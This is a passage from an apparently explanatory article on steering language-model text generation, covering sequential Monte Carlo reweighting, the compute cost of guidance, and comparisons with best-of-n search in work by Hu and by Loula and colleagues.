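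The sampled texts won't always split evenly between A and B, and if they all begin with B, reweighting can't create one that begins with A. In this example, a final text drawn by weight would begin with A 50% of the time with one candidate, 56% with two and 61% with ten. Longer texts need more candidates because differences in weight multiply. Copying promising texts focuses computation on them, but after several rounds all the remaining texts may share the same opening.

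Guidance needs two model runs per token, so generating ten texts at once takes 20 runs per token, compared with one for ordinary generation of a single text. Running the texts in parallel saves time but not computation. The extra computation seems easiest to justify for structured output, such as the code and database queries on which Loula and colleagues found that better approximations to the whole-text distribution also gave better results.

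Hu and colleagues compared their steering method with two searches that, like sequential Monte Carlo, develop several texts. One wrote eight complete answers and kept the best. The other extended partial answers by 16 tokens at a time and kept the best two of eight. Steering about 20% of tokens matched the first search with roughly a quarter of the computation, and steering 20% to 40% matched the second with between a quarter and a half. The comparison doesn't directly test sequential Monte Carlo, which samples texts in proportion to their weight, while these searches keep the highest-scoring ones.

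These approaches can be combined. Hu and colleagues used sparse steering to generate candidates, then picked the best one. This took three to six times fewer model runs than picking from unsteered candidates to reach similar quality. A search can only choose from what the model writes, so it needs fewer candidates when they are better.

Sequential Monte Carlo can still produce broken text at high strength. As α rises, the whole-text distribution it approximates shifts towards the text with the largest total contrast, whether or not that text makes sense. Using more candidates makes the approximation more accurate, which could make the output worse. At high strength, the method would still need to restrict the tokens available at each step.
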